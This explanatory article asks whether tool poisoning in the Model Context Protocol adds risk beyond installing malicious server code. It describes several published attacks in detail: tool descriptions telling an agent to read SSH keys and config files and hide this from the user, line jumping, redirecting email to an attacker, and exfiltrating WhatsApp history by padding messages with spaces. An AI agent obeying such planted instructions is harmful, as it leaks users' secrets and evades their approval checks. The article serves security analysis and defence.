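# Does tool poisoning add risk beyond installing untrusted code?

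## What does a tool server supply, and how can its text become an attack?

Tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions for a user. Agents act through tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, read a file or query a database. Outside suppliers write many of these tools, and each one comes with a description that the model reads to learn what the tool does and when to use it. An attacker who supplies a tool can hide instructions to the model in that description. How much the attacker gains by this is in dispute, because the attacker also supplies the tool's code, and malicious code can do harm on its own.

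Most of the dispute concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard and lists business, finance, law and software development among the fields that use it. The weakness also exists outside MCP. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a security researcher's walk-through of the protocol, demonstrates it on ChatGPT's older "actions" system, where a sentence in an interface description was enough to control the model's reply.

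The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page describes a system of hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It manages the link to the language model, keeps the full conversation and controls which connections are permitted. A tool server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host creates a client, which connects only to that server. (Security researchers often use "MCP client" to mean the whole host application.) By design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host is responsible for enforcing this separation.

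A tool server is either local or remote. The host launches a local server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over the process's standard input and output, as the Model Context Protocol documentation explains. A remote server runs on its operator's machine, and the host reaches it over the network. The Model Context Protocol overview gives the filesystem server that Claude Desktop launches as an example of a local server, and the server that the software company Sentry runs on its own platform as an example of a remote one. Both kinds use the same message format.

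### From connection to call

Suppose a user adds a weather server so that an agent can give weather reports. If the server is local, the host's configuration file now contains a command that launches it. Embrace The Red traced this process in Claude Desktop, which reads the file each time it starts and runs the commands in it. If the server is remote, the configuration contains a network address, and the host doesn't launch anything.

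The host then asks the server for its list of tools. In older versions of MCP, this request came after a handshake in which the host and server agreed on a protocol version and a set of features. The July 2026 revision drops the handshake and puts that information in every request, but the host still asks for the tool list.

The server returns an entry for each tool. In the weather example on the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, the entry has a name, a display title, a one-line description of what the tool does, and a schema that declares one parameter, the location, with its own short description. Names, descriptions and parameter definitions make up the tool metadata, and the server's supplier writes all of it. The specification recommends a maximum length and a character set for names, but a description is free prose.

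Next the host merges the tool lists from all connected servers into one registry and places the metadata in the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next words. The model therefore sees the weather tool alongside whatever else the user has connected. Embrace The Red got Claude to print the relevant part of its system prompt, the standing text that a host puts before the conversation, and found that it contained the titles, descriptions and parameter names the server had sent.

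When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model proposes a call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The model doesn't execute the call. The host finds the right server and may ask the user to approve. MCP recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call, and that the host should show the user the inputs before sending them. Host developers are responsible for these safeguards, and the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) page states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. The NSA adds that an already approved server can often change what it does without a new prompt to the user. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this a rug pull.

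Once the call is approved, or if a standing approval already covers it, the host sends the call and the tool's code runs. The server returns a result, the host adds it to the conversation, and the model reads that too.

### Code that a machine executes, text that a model reads

A user who connects a server therefore accepts two things, usually with one click. The protocol's maintainers observed in a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions.

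A local server's code runs on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol security guidance describes such servers as binaries that run with the same privileges as the host, and it warns that a malicious one can execute any command those privileges allow. A host that offers one-click installation must therefore show the user the exact launch command, without truncation. The server also starts before the agent calls any tool, so a malicious one can begin reading files as soon as the host launches it, unless a sandbox (which limits the files, network addresses and system functions a program can use) prevents it.

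A remote server's code runs on the operator's machine, so it cannot open a file on the user's disk. It works with what the host sends, which is the values in each call and any credentials the user has granted to that server. Flaws in the host can give the server more access. The security guidance describes hosts that can end up running an attacker's commands because they open the server's login web address without checking it.

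Whether the server is local or remote, the host places its text in the model's context. The text doesn't execute, so it has an effect only if the model acts on it. The model then acts with the agent's authority, which is everything the agent may do for the user through all its tools, accounts and granted approvals. Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program in this position, one that someone tricks into using its own legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

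The trick works because the model receives instructions and information through one channel. According to the maintainers' March post, language models follow instructions that appear in content, and they cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection in which the attacker puts instructions in tool metadata to make the model act against the user's interest. The metadata arrives when the agent connects to the server, whereas an injection in an email or web page reaches the model only when the agent fetches it, and one in a tool's result only after the tool is called.

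A server can supply false metadata without poisoning a tool in this sense. MCP lets a server attach annotations to a tool, such as one marking it read-only. The maintainers point out that a server can mark a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, so hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. A false annotation misleads the host or the user about the code, but the harm comes from the code, and the annotation gives the model no instruction.

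### Invariant's addition tool

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, a developer of security software for agents. The notification's first experiment used a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also takes a text parameter that looks like a harmless side note. Its single line of code returns the sum without opening a file, contacting a network address or using the side note.

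The description begins by stating that the tool adds two numbers. A longer passage then instructs the model to read two files on the user's machine before using the tool and to pass their contents in the spare parameter, on the pretext that the tool will otherwise fail. One is Cursor's configuration file, which lists its tool servers and often contains the passwords or access keys for them. The other is the user's private SSH key, which gives access to remote machines without a password. The passage also instructs the model not to mention the files and to fill its answer with an explanation of arithmetic.

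Invariant connected this server to Cursor and asked for a sum. The agent read the files and put their contents into the call. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed a short summary with the tool's name. Even the expanded view didn't show the full input, so the key never appeared on screen and the call looked like an addition.

Each component worked normally in this attack. Cursor used file access that the user had given it for programming work, and the server's code received a value that it had declared as a parameter. A reviewer who read the one line of code but skipped the description above it would have found nothing wrong. The printed function discards the side note, so a real thief would need something on the server's side that keeps it. This is trivial for the operator of a remote server, because the call itself carries the key across the network. On a local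 server, the key has only moved between processes on the user's machine, and some code must still send it out.

Invariant published screenshots of the experiment but no attack success rate (the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction), so the experiment shows that the attack can work but not how often. Later tests suggest that the result was not limited to one early version. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes trials in November 2025 that tested seven hosts, including Cursor 1.6.45, with four kinds of poisoned tool, one of which targeted sensitive files. The choice of host evidently matters a good deal, since a companion paper, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), rates Cursor as highly susceptible, including to the abuse of hidden parameters, but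 reports strong guardrails in Claude Desktop.

### Before any tool runs

In Invariant's first experiment the agent called the poisoned tool, but a server can influence an agent that never calls any of its tools. Later in April 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits described this attack in *Jumping the line* and named it "line jumping". The host requests the tool list when it connects and adds the descriptions to the model's context, so a poisoned description is there before the user sends the first request. It can influence everything the agent does from then on.

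Trail of Bits gives the example of a tool that supposedly reports on the user's workstation. Its description claims that the machine runs an unusual operating system on which every command needs a certain prefix. The prefix is a command that makes the user's home directory readable and writable for every account on the machine. According to the description, the rule applies even to questions that don't require the tool. The hosts and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools. Embrace The Red got the same effect with a tool description that contained a harmless instruction for Claude to tell a joke and then not use the tool. Claude complied.

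Trail of Bits concluded that line jumping bypasses MCP's rule of consent before every call. No approval covers the poisoned text, but the conclusion is only partly right about the damage, because the altered command still has to run through some other tool. A host that asks before running commands will show it to the user at that point. The firm argues that this check is weak in practice because many code editors let users switch on automatic execution, and people tend to consult an agent on unfamiliar subjects, where they are less able to notice a strange prefix. When the poisoned text reaches the model also depends on the host, since MCP does not dictate how an application manages the model's context. A host that withheld a description until the user chose that server would leave less time for the text to affect the model.

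### The added risk

These experiments show that text alone can do harm while the code stays innocent. The critics of the concept have a different attacker in mind, one who writes the code as well and can make it as malicious as the text. For that attacker the relevant quantity is the added risk:

added risk = P(harm | malicious code and poisoned metadata) − P(harm | malicious code alone)

Both probabilities refer to the same harm, such as the theft of an SSH key, and to the same deployment, including the host, sandbox and approval settings. Let *c* be the probability that the code does the harm by itself and *m* the probability that the text does. In the simple case where the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*). Subtracting *c* gives the risk added by the text, *m*(1 − *c*). If *m* is 0.6, an invented value, the poisoned description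 adds 3 percentage points when the code would steal the key 95 times in 100 anyway, and 60 points when the code cannot reach the key.

The formula's assumption of independence is a simplification. Poisoned text might expose the server as malicious and lead the user to remove it, code included, in which case the added risk could even be negative. Still, under the formula the added risk depends as much on *c* as on *m*, so a high attack success rate, which measures only *m*, cannot settle the dispute. In Invariant's experiment, *c* was zero because the server's code only added two numbers. When an attacker can write any code, the question is in which deployments, and for which harms, poisoned metadata makes harm more likely than the server's code alone already does, and by how much.

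## Why would a malicious server need to poison its metadata at all?

The critics' answer, for a local server, is that it wouldn't. Running the server already gives its author everything that poisoned text could ask the agent for. The critics mostly make this point in a sentence or two, but written out in full the argument runs as follows:

1. The user runs the server as a local process, and it has the user's own privileges.
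2. The server's code can therefore read any file, run any command and contact any network address that the user can.
3. Anything that poisoned metadata could make the agent fetch or do lies within those same privileges.
4. The code can do it at least as reliably as the agent, because the code doesn't depend on a model's compliance.
5. Poisoned metadata therefore gives the attacker nothing new.

This argument holds whether or not code and text succeed independently of each other. As long as the text doesn't interfere with the code, the added risk is the probability that the text succeeds where the code fails. According to the critics, this never happens. If the user has no SSH key, for example, both routes fail. Even if there are a few such cases, the added risk cannot exceed 1 − *c*, however reliably the model follows instructions. A critic can therefore accept every published experiment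 on tool poisoning and still think the attack hardly matters.

### Two ways to steal an SSH key

Invariant's addition tool targeted the user's private SSH key. A malicious local server can steal that key directly with a few lines of code. The host launches the server, which opens the key file in the user's home directory and sends the contents to the attacker's address. All this can happen before the user types anything. The host's approval dialog never appears, because it covers the agent's tool calls and the agent hasn't made one.

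Stealing the key through metadata takes more steps. The host has to put the poisoned description in the model's context, the user has to ask for something that makes the agent use the tool, and the model has to follow the hidden instruction. The agent also needs a way to read the file, and the user has to approve the call or have approved such calls in advance. Even then, the local server's code has to send the key out.

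That last step is the same network request that ends the direct theft. An attacker willing to write that request could add a line that opens the file and steal the key without involving the model. The attacker could instead have the agent send the key through another tool, such as email, but then the model would have to follow one more suspicious instruction. Attackers do steal data directly in practice. For example, postmark-mcp, a server for sending email, contained code that copied its users' messages to an outside address.

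### Who makes the argument

The article *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security* retold Invariant's attacks. When Hacker News users discussed it in April 2025, a commenter called anaisbetts objected that none of the attacks crosses a privilege boundary. A server that runs with the user's privileges can already read the SSH keys, the commenter wrote, so tricking an AI into reading them is a strange way to get them. In the commenter's view, the remaining complaints apply equally to the JavaScript package registry npm and to VS Code extensions.

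Den Delimarsky, who was then working on a proposal for MCP's authorization rules, made the same point in den.dev's *Old Security Rakes In New MCP Yards*. He asked readers to think of a local server as a downloaded program and a remote server as a web service that may ask for access to their accounts. He wrote that an unknown program on the user's own computer "doesn't need prompt injection to exfiltrate data". He advised treating local servers like other local software by installing them from trusted sources, checking their signatures and running unknown ones in a sandbox or virtual machine.

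The argument came up again in June 2025 over *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), an article from the security company CyberArk. Kosman argued that earlier research had focused too narrowly on tool descriptions, since an attacker can poison any part of a tool's schema. One example was an addition function with a harmless description and a parameter named to request the contents of the user's SSH key. In the Hacker News discussion of *Poison everywhere* (2025), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (simonw) liked the example but thought it added little to a known problem, that any tool a user installs could do terrible things. Another commenter, calrain, replied that this is true of any third-party code, and AdieuToLogic called it a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they choose to install.

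Willison accepts only part of the objection, however. He said in the same comment that the danger is greater when a malicious tool is installed alongside others, such as one that reads files. Two months earlier, Willison (2025) had called rug pulls and shadowing "a huge issue". (Shadowing means using one server's metadata to change how the agent uses another server's tools.) His June comment mainly advises users to be careful what they install, as they should have been before. That can be good advice even if poisoned metadata does give an attacker something new.

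### The airtight hatchway

Anaisbetts supported the objection by linking to a 2006 blog post by Raymond Chen, a veteran Windows developer at Microsoft. Chen has been writing for about twenty years about vulnerability reports that don't describe vulnerabilities, and he titles these posts with a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. wiert.me's *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (2025) reproduces the passage, in which Ford has thought of a way to escape, but it only works from the other side of an airtight hatchway that has just sealed behind him and Arthur. Chen draws the rule that an attack exposes a vulnerability only if it gives the attacker a privilege that the attack didn't already require.

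In Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2007), Chen critiques a typical vulnerability report. The attacker installs a rogue service or driver, logs on as an ordinary user, performs some unusual operation and becomes an administrator. But only an administrator can install a service, and an administrator can already promote any user with a single command, so the attacker gains no rights they didn't have at the start.

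Most of Chen's examples involve administrators, whereas a local tool server usually has only an ordinary user's privileges. In two posts from early 2023, Chen applied the rule to ordinary users. He dismissed a report about reading a user's saved passwords because only the user can read them, so the attacker must already control the user's account. Much the same is true of an SSH key. Chen wrote about similar reports in 2024 and July 2026. In the July post, which has the same title (2026), he compared the report to complaining that a door lock is insecure because someone inside can open it.

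The rule is narrower than people sometimes assume, because a company can reject a vulnerability report under it and still think the behaviour is bad. Chen (2013) discusses a report that a file with a certain name, placed in a certain directory, could force a machine to restart. Microsoft agreed to fix this, but Chen denied that it was a security vulnerability, since the directory was open only to administrators, who can shut the machine down anyway.

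Chen's rule also depends on where the boundaries are. Chen's are those Windows enforces between users and administrators. MCP hosts try to enforce others, such as the separation between servers. If an attacker used poisoned metadata to cross one of these boundaries, and couldn't have crossed it with code, the attacker would have gained a privilege. Chen's rule would then support treating the attack as a vulnerability.

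### The MCP project's security policy

The MCP project uses the same reasoning to decide which bug reports count as security reports. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* covers the specification and the official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build hosts and servers. According to the policy, the SDKs don't protect either side of a stdio connection, the standard input and output link between a host and a local server, if the other side is malicious. Once someone runs a malicious server, it "already has arbitrary code execution", and a client launches the server process itself, so it has control of that process anyway.

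Under the policy, if a flaw only lets a local server crash, hang or exhaust its client, or lets the client do the same to the server, the maintainers want an ordinary bug report, not a security advisory. Chen made a similar ruling in a December 2010 post about a program that crashes another program at the same security level.

The passage supports the critics' first two premises, and it carries weight because it comes from the protocol's maintainers. But they are deciding which defects in their libraries deserve a security advisory, and a poisoned description needs no such defect, because the library delivers the text as it should. The passage therefore doesn't show that the maintainers have dismissed tool poisoning. The project's Security Interest Group also continues to work on the wider problem. Model Context Protocol lists among the group's tasks a shared threat model for MCP and requirements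 for establishing that a server is what it claims to be.

The maintainers still treat a report as in scope if an attacker can reach the faulty code over a remote transport, or if the flaw allows an escape from a sandbox. They add that the stdio transport is not a sandbox, so anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges has to enforce the restriction by other means. The claim that a server "already has" code execution is therefore about local servers, and its strength depends on what the surrounding system lets their code do.

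### The OX Security dispute

The way local servers are launched became a matter of public dispute in April 2026, when the security company OX Security announced in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that it had found a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. To start a local server, a program passes a command and its arguments to the SDK, which runs whatever command it receives, according to OX Security's technical account. If the command starts a tool server, the program gets a connection to it. If the command deletes files instead, the program gets an error message, but only after the files are gone.

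This is dangerous when a stranger can choose the command, which OX found was possible in several products. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who opened its web interface. With the token, an outsider could submit a server configuration and run commands on the machine that hosted LangFlow. OX found more than 915 LangFlow instances open to the internet. The developers of Flowise had foreseen the problem and permitted only certain commands. OX got past the restriction in one step, because one of the permitted commands, npx, can run other commands.

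OX, which sells a product that detects the problem, reported executing commands on six live platforms and estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable. It also submitted a malicious trial server to 11 MCP registries, where users look for servers, and 9 accepted it. This result supports critics who doubt that tool poisoning adds risk, since it suggests that an attacker can get malicious code in front of users without much trouble.

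OX asked Anthropic to restrict the SDK to preset commands, or at least to make developers set a flag that marks arbitrary commands as unsafe. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX's account that Anthropic considers the launch mechanism a secure default and leaves developers to check their users' input. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* quotes Anthropic telling OX that the attack requires the user to explicitly permit a change to a file. That reply fits a code editor that keeps its server list in a file on the user's machine, but it doesn't obviously address the LangFlow case, in which the attacker submits the configuration over the network. Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with stdio adapters, and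 kept the responsibility with developers. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers, could not be expected to find and fix the problem one by one.

In a January 2010 post, Chen responds to a similar complaint, which blames a scripting component because a script can use it to overwrite files on a web server. The attack works only if the server lets strangers upload scripts and then runs them with full system rights, and Chen blames the person who configured the server that way. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument in its defence. But Chen concedes that the complaint might have some merit if the insecure configuration were the default, and OX's case is largely about defaults and missing warnings.

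Readers of Hackaday's *How Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) disagreed in the same way. One argued that nobody would blame HTTP if the owner of an Apache web server configured it to format the disk. Another answered that Apache doesn't come configured to do that and usually runs with limited permissions.

OX's complaint and Anthropic's defence both assume that starting a local server means running the code its command names. The two sides disagree about who should be able to choose the command and who has to check it. That disagreement makes no difference when a user installs a malicious local server in the ordinary way, because the user has chosen to run the attacker's code.

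One of OX's cases does count against the critics. Windsurf is a code editor whose agent can edit the file that lists the editor's tool servers. OX built a website that delivered a hidden instruction to Windsurf. The agent added a new server to the file, and Windsurf immediately ran that entry's command on the user's machine. OX calls this a zero-click attack, although the victim first has to visit the site and copy a prompt from it. The attack isn't tool poisoning, because the instruction came from a web page rather than tool metadata. But the critics' argument doesn't apply here, because the attacker had no code on the machine until the model acted on the text.

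### Where the premises hold

The objection is valid, in the sense that its conclusion follows if the premises are true. Each premise holds only under certain conditions:

| Premise | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs with the user's privileges | A local server | The server runs on its operator's machine |
| The code can do whatever the user can | No sandbox | A sandbox blocks the files or network addresses the code needs |
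| The agent can do nothing that the code cannot | A target within the reach of a process on the user's machine | The agent has authority that such a process can't use |
| The code is at least as reliable as the agent | No effective review of the code | A reviewer would reject the malicious code but pass the text |

Defenders of the concept raised the first condition almost at once. In the April 2025 discussion, wanderingbort replied to anaisbetts that the server in Invariant's scenario is remote, and that the agent reads the user's files and sends them to an operator who otherwise couldn't get at them. Invariant's notification was written by lbeurerkellner, who agreed that package managers should check the code of the local servers they install. He said the problem was in the metadata, which all servers place in the same context. Invariant therefore doesn't dispute that a malicious local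 server can do harm directly.

The objection partly holds for remote servers too. Delimarsky points out that when a user gives a remote server access to an email account, the user can't know what the operator does with the messages. The operator can copy the whole mailbox without poisoning anything. But the operator can do this only with data the user has given that server access to, which doesn't normally include an SSH key on the user's disk.

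In the June discussion, meander_water wrote that running the server in a sandbox would easily prevent the attack. Another commenter, tuananh, had built a sandbox that blocks file and network access by default, and argued that a server inside it couldn't send out a stolen key. Sandboxing is a good defense against malicious code but a weaker one against poisoned metadata, because the host still has to receive the server's tool list, and the agent that reads it may be outside the sandbox. If the sandbox works, *c* falls towards zero for the SSH key, and any remaining risk from the server depends on what its text can make the agent do.

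In the April discussion, a commenter called jstanley argued that tool poisoning lets one tool's supplier make the AI use another tool, so a user who connects a weather tool may be giving the weather company access to everything else the agent can use. OJFord asked whether this was any different from a VS Code plugin, which gets the same file access as the editor. Jstanley answered that it was more like every plugin having access to all the other plugins. OJFord's comparison is right for the SSH key, because a local server and the agent can both read it from the same disk. It is less convincing for a company database that the agent can query through another server, because the malicious server's process may have no login for the database.

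The remaining premise is about reliability, and Chen's rule doesn't help much with it. The rule compares what an attacker can do before and after the attack, while the premise concerns what happens in practice. A local server can read an SSH key, but it will only do so if its author has written the code, and someone who reads the source may notice a line that opens a private key. If a reviewer then rejects the server, the attacker never gets to use the server's privileges on the user's machine. An attacker might therefore do better with harmless code and a poisoned description, if the reviewer reads descriptions less carefully than code.

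Delimarsky, one of the critics, recommends sandboxes for unknown servers and prefers servers that have had a security audit or whose source the community can read. OX, another critic, also recommends sandboxes. These precautions limit what malicious code can do but leave the metadata unchanged. The critics' objection is therefore strongest for users who run unknown programs with full privileges and no review, and each precaution weakens it.

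## What can poisoned metadata reach that the server's own code cannot?

One of the critics' premises is that the agent can do nothing for an attacker that the server's code cannot do itself. This holds if everything within the agent's authority, *A*, is also within the code's reach, *C*. *C* includes all the data and actions that the server's process can get at without the agent's help, including anything it can open with passwords or keys it finds. Poisoned metadata works only through the agent, so it can't reach anything outside *A*, and it adds reach only where *A* contains something that *C* doesn't.

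For an asset in *A* but not in *C*, the code always fails, so *c* is zero and the added risk is *m*, the probability that the text succeeds. For an asset in both sets, the added risk is small when the code reliably reaches it. If the agent has no way to reach the asset, *m* is zero and the text adds no risk. *A* is only an upper limit on what the text can reach, since the model may ignore the instruction or the user may refuse the call.

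Each server that the user connects after installing the malicious one enlarges *A*, but it enlarges *C* only if the malicious server's process can obtain the new login.

### Hardy's compiler

Computer security has dealt with this kind of gap for decades. Norm Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

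Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that the company kept in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The customer didn't have permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records.

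In Hardy's view, the fundamental fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He doesn't blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct until someone gave the compiler the licence. A special check for the name BILL wouldn't have solved the problem, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two sources, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer would then hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name.

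*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, reduces Hardy's case to four conditions: the requester lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the requester sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. If the requester is a malicious server and the deputy is the agent, the first two conditions mean that the asset is in *A* but not in *C*. The critics object that the first condition fails when the server is local and the asset is an SSH key.

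Hardy also mentions a "companion problem", the Trojan horse. A program runs with the authority of whoever runs it, and a malicious program can abuse that authority. A malicious local server can attack both through its code, which is a Trojan horse, and through its metadata, which is meant to turn the agent into a confused deputy.

### The agent as deputy

The user lends their authority to an AI agent, but the server's author instructs the agent by writing in the metadata. The host can check whether the agent may use a tool, and it may ask the user to approve the call. It normally doesn't check whether the person who wrote the instruction has authority for the action.

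*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check needs two records, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. A host with only the first record can tell that the user let the agent send mail, but not that a weather server's description supplied the recipient's address. The paper describes prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content causes the agent to act with the user's authority.

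The check is harder to add to a model than it was to Tymshare's compiler. The compiler received the customer's file name as a separate input, so a programmer could have tied the customer's authority to that input. A model receives the user's request and every server's metadata together, and any of that text can influence any part of the tool call. Willison calls models "extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks" because they trust any text that sounds convincing.

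*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack differently, as one in which the agent has a permission that the user lacks. For example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries when only the agent can open the personnel database. In tool poisoning, the user is normally entitled to the data, but the server's author is not.

### Redirected mail

The second experiment in Invariant Labs' April 2025 notification shows an agent acting as a deputy in this way. Invariant connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with a bogus tool for adding numbers. After a first line about addition, the bogus tool's description instructed the model to send all mail to the attacker's address and put the real recipient in the body. The pretext was that this prevented "proxying issues", and that otherwise the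 application would crash and lose all its data.

When the user asked Cursor to send an email, it sent the message to the attacker, even if the user had named someone else. The changed address appeared only in the arguments of the call. The agent didn't need to call the addition tool, so the user's log could show only a trusted tool sending an email.

This shadowing gave the malicious server the contents of the user's outgoing mail and some control over an account for which it had no login of its own. The experiment didn't test whether the server's code could have found a login.

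*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes a less noticeable version in which the poisoned text makes the agent add a blind-copy recipient to a message. The intended recipient would still get the message, so neither they nor the sender would have an obvious reason to suspect anything.

### The WhatsApp history

Six days after the notification, Invariant demonstrated a theft of private messages in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The agent was connected to a trusted server that could list the user's WhatsApp chats and send messages, and to the attacker's server, which offered a fact of the day. When the host first launched the attacker's server, the tool's description was harmless and the user approved it. On the second launch, the server supplied a poisoned description, and the host didn't alert the user to the change.

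The new text instructed the model to redirect every outgoing WhatsApp message to the attacker's number. It also told the model to attach the result if the agent had already listed the user's chats, supposedly so that a proxy could verify the user's identity. Cursor followed the instructions. The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, and the stolen messages were sent through WhatsApp itself, so the attacker's server didn't need a network connection to send them.

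Invariant writes that the attack can take the user's entire chat history "when in context". The poisoned instructions covered only the result of an earlier listing, so the user had to ask for the chats first and then send a message. The attack didn't take anything the agent hadn't listed. Invariant doesn't report how many times it ran the attack.

The user did have to approve the message. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, but a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text far to the right, where the user would see it only by scrolling. The NSA retells the demonstration in its May 2026 guidance and states that the data left "without user notice or approval", but Invariant's own account is more precise. A host could have given the user a fair chance to stop the message by showing all of it. Willison adds that hosts could prevent the switch of descriptions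 by showing users the original text and alerting them whenever it changes.

Invariant soon extended the demonstration to an attacker who had no server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. Invariant found this slightly harder, and had to disguise the text as the end of a message record. It suggests this may be because models treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions. Since the attack still worked, metadata is only one of several ways outsiders can reach *A*.

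### Tests on other hosts and models

Invariant showed both attacks on Cursor. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, tested mail shadowing on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, each with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on Claude Desktop, which supported only Claude Sonnet 4. They ran each experiment five times on each of the ten combinations of host and model. Their poisoned text was again in the description of an addition tool, but it was much shorter than Invariant's and mainly told the model to remember that the actual recipient for the mail tool was the attacker's address.

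The attack worked on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline in most settings, but failed in one case with GPT-4o in Windsurf. Only Claude Desktop checked a call's parameters. It sometimes blocked the call with a message about its usage policy, but at other times displayed the message and made the call anyway. All the hosts except Cline collapsed the details by default, so their users saw only a confirmation that the agent had sent the email.

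Li and Gao offer these runs as evidence that the attack is feasible and make no broader claim about success rates. All three models are more than a year old. A more serious limitation for the dispute with the critics is that Li and Gao's attacker controls only the metadata. Their tests show that text can reach *A*, but they don't compare this with what malicious code on the same machine could have done.

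Other researchers have used metadata to collect the output of trusted tools. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a malicious tool presented as a security check. Its name and description persuade the model to run it after every other tool and give it that tool's output. *Les Dissonances* (2025) found a similar weakness outside MCP, in agents built with the LangChain and LlamaIndex frameworks. In one experiment, a malicious tool collected data from a trusted flight-search tool by posing as a useful next step in planning the trip.

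Metadata can also sometimes get a server data that the user meant for another server without fooling the model. Li and Gao found that when two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always ran the tool it had listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. A malicious server high in the list could therefore receive mail meant for a trusted one. This isn't tool poisoning, because the metadata contains no instruction.

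Attacks seem to succeed more often when more servers are connected. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tested agents with one compromised server. The attack succeeded 47.8% of the time when that server was the only one and 78.3% of the time when there were five. With five servers, the attack spread to the operations of other servers 72.4% of the time. A compromised server can also put instructions in its tool results, so metadata may not account for all of this. But the increase is what one would expect if *A* grows with every server the user connects.

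### Six assets on one machine

The table below compares the two sets for particular assets. It assumes a malicious local server that runs outside any sandbox with the user's own privileges, which is the case the critics have in mind.

| Asset | Does the code reach it? | Does poisoned metadata reach it? | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private key on disk | Yes | Yes, if the agent can read the file | Code: a few lines. Metadata: a compliant model, usually an approval, and a way to send the key out |
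| Another server's token in a configuration file | Yes | Yes, by reading the file or by using that server's tools | Code: a few lines. Metadata: a compliant model and usually an approval |
| A token held by a cloud provider | Not directly | It can use the token through the agent but can't copy it | Code: find another way into the account. Metadata: a compliant model and usually an approval |
| The current conversation | Only what the host saves on disk or sends to the server | Yes | Code: find and read the host's files. Metadata: a compliant model and a tool that can carry the text out |
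| An approval already given | Only by tampering with the host | Yes | Code: take over the host or its settings. Metadata: a compliant model and a call that the approval covers |
| An action logged under the user's name | Yes, with the user's token | Yes | Code: steal a token first. Metadata: a compliant model and usually an approval |

The server's own code can read a key on disk more reliably than poisoned metadata can. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* reports that in tests, Claude Desktop refused to read sensitive files for a poisoned tool even when it had permission to open them, whereas Cursor read them and passed on the contents. A program that opened the files directly would have succeeded in both cases.

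**Access keys in configuration files.** Trail of Bits found that many MCP programs store long-term access keys for outside services as plain text on the user's disk, often in files that every account on the machine can read. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tool code, lists searching such files for credentials as one thing a tool can do once an agent runs it. Poisoned metadata can get the agent to use another server's key without anyone seeing the key, but an attacker whose code can copy the key has little need for this.

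**The token held by a cloud provider.** Some services keep the user's login tokens on their own machines and make the calls from there. A process on the user's computer can't copy such a token, but poisoned metadata can make the agent use it. This looks like the clearest case of an asset in *A* and outside *C*, though it qualifies only if the code has no other way into the account. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that an installed server can read the user's browser cookies, which may give access to the same account. Invariant notes that Cursor's configuration file can contain credentials for whole workflow platforms such as Zapier. Someone who steals a platform credential may be able to use the accounts behind it without seeing their tokens.

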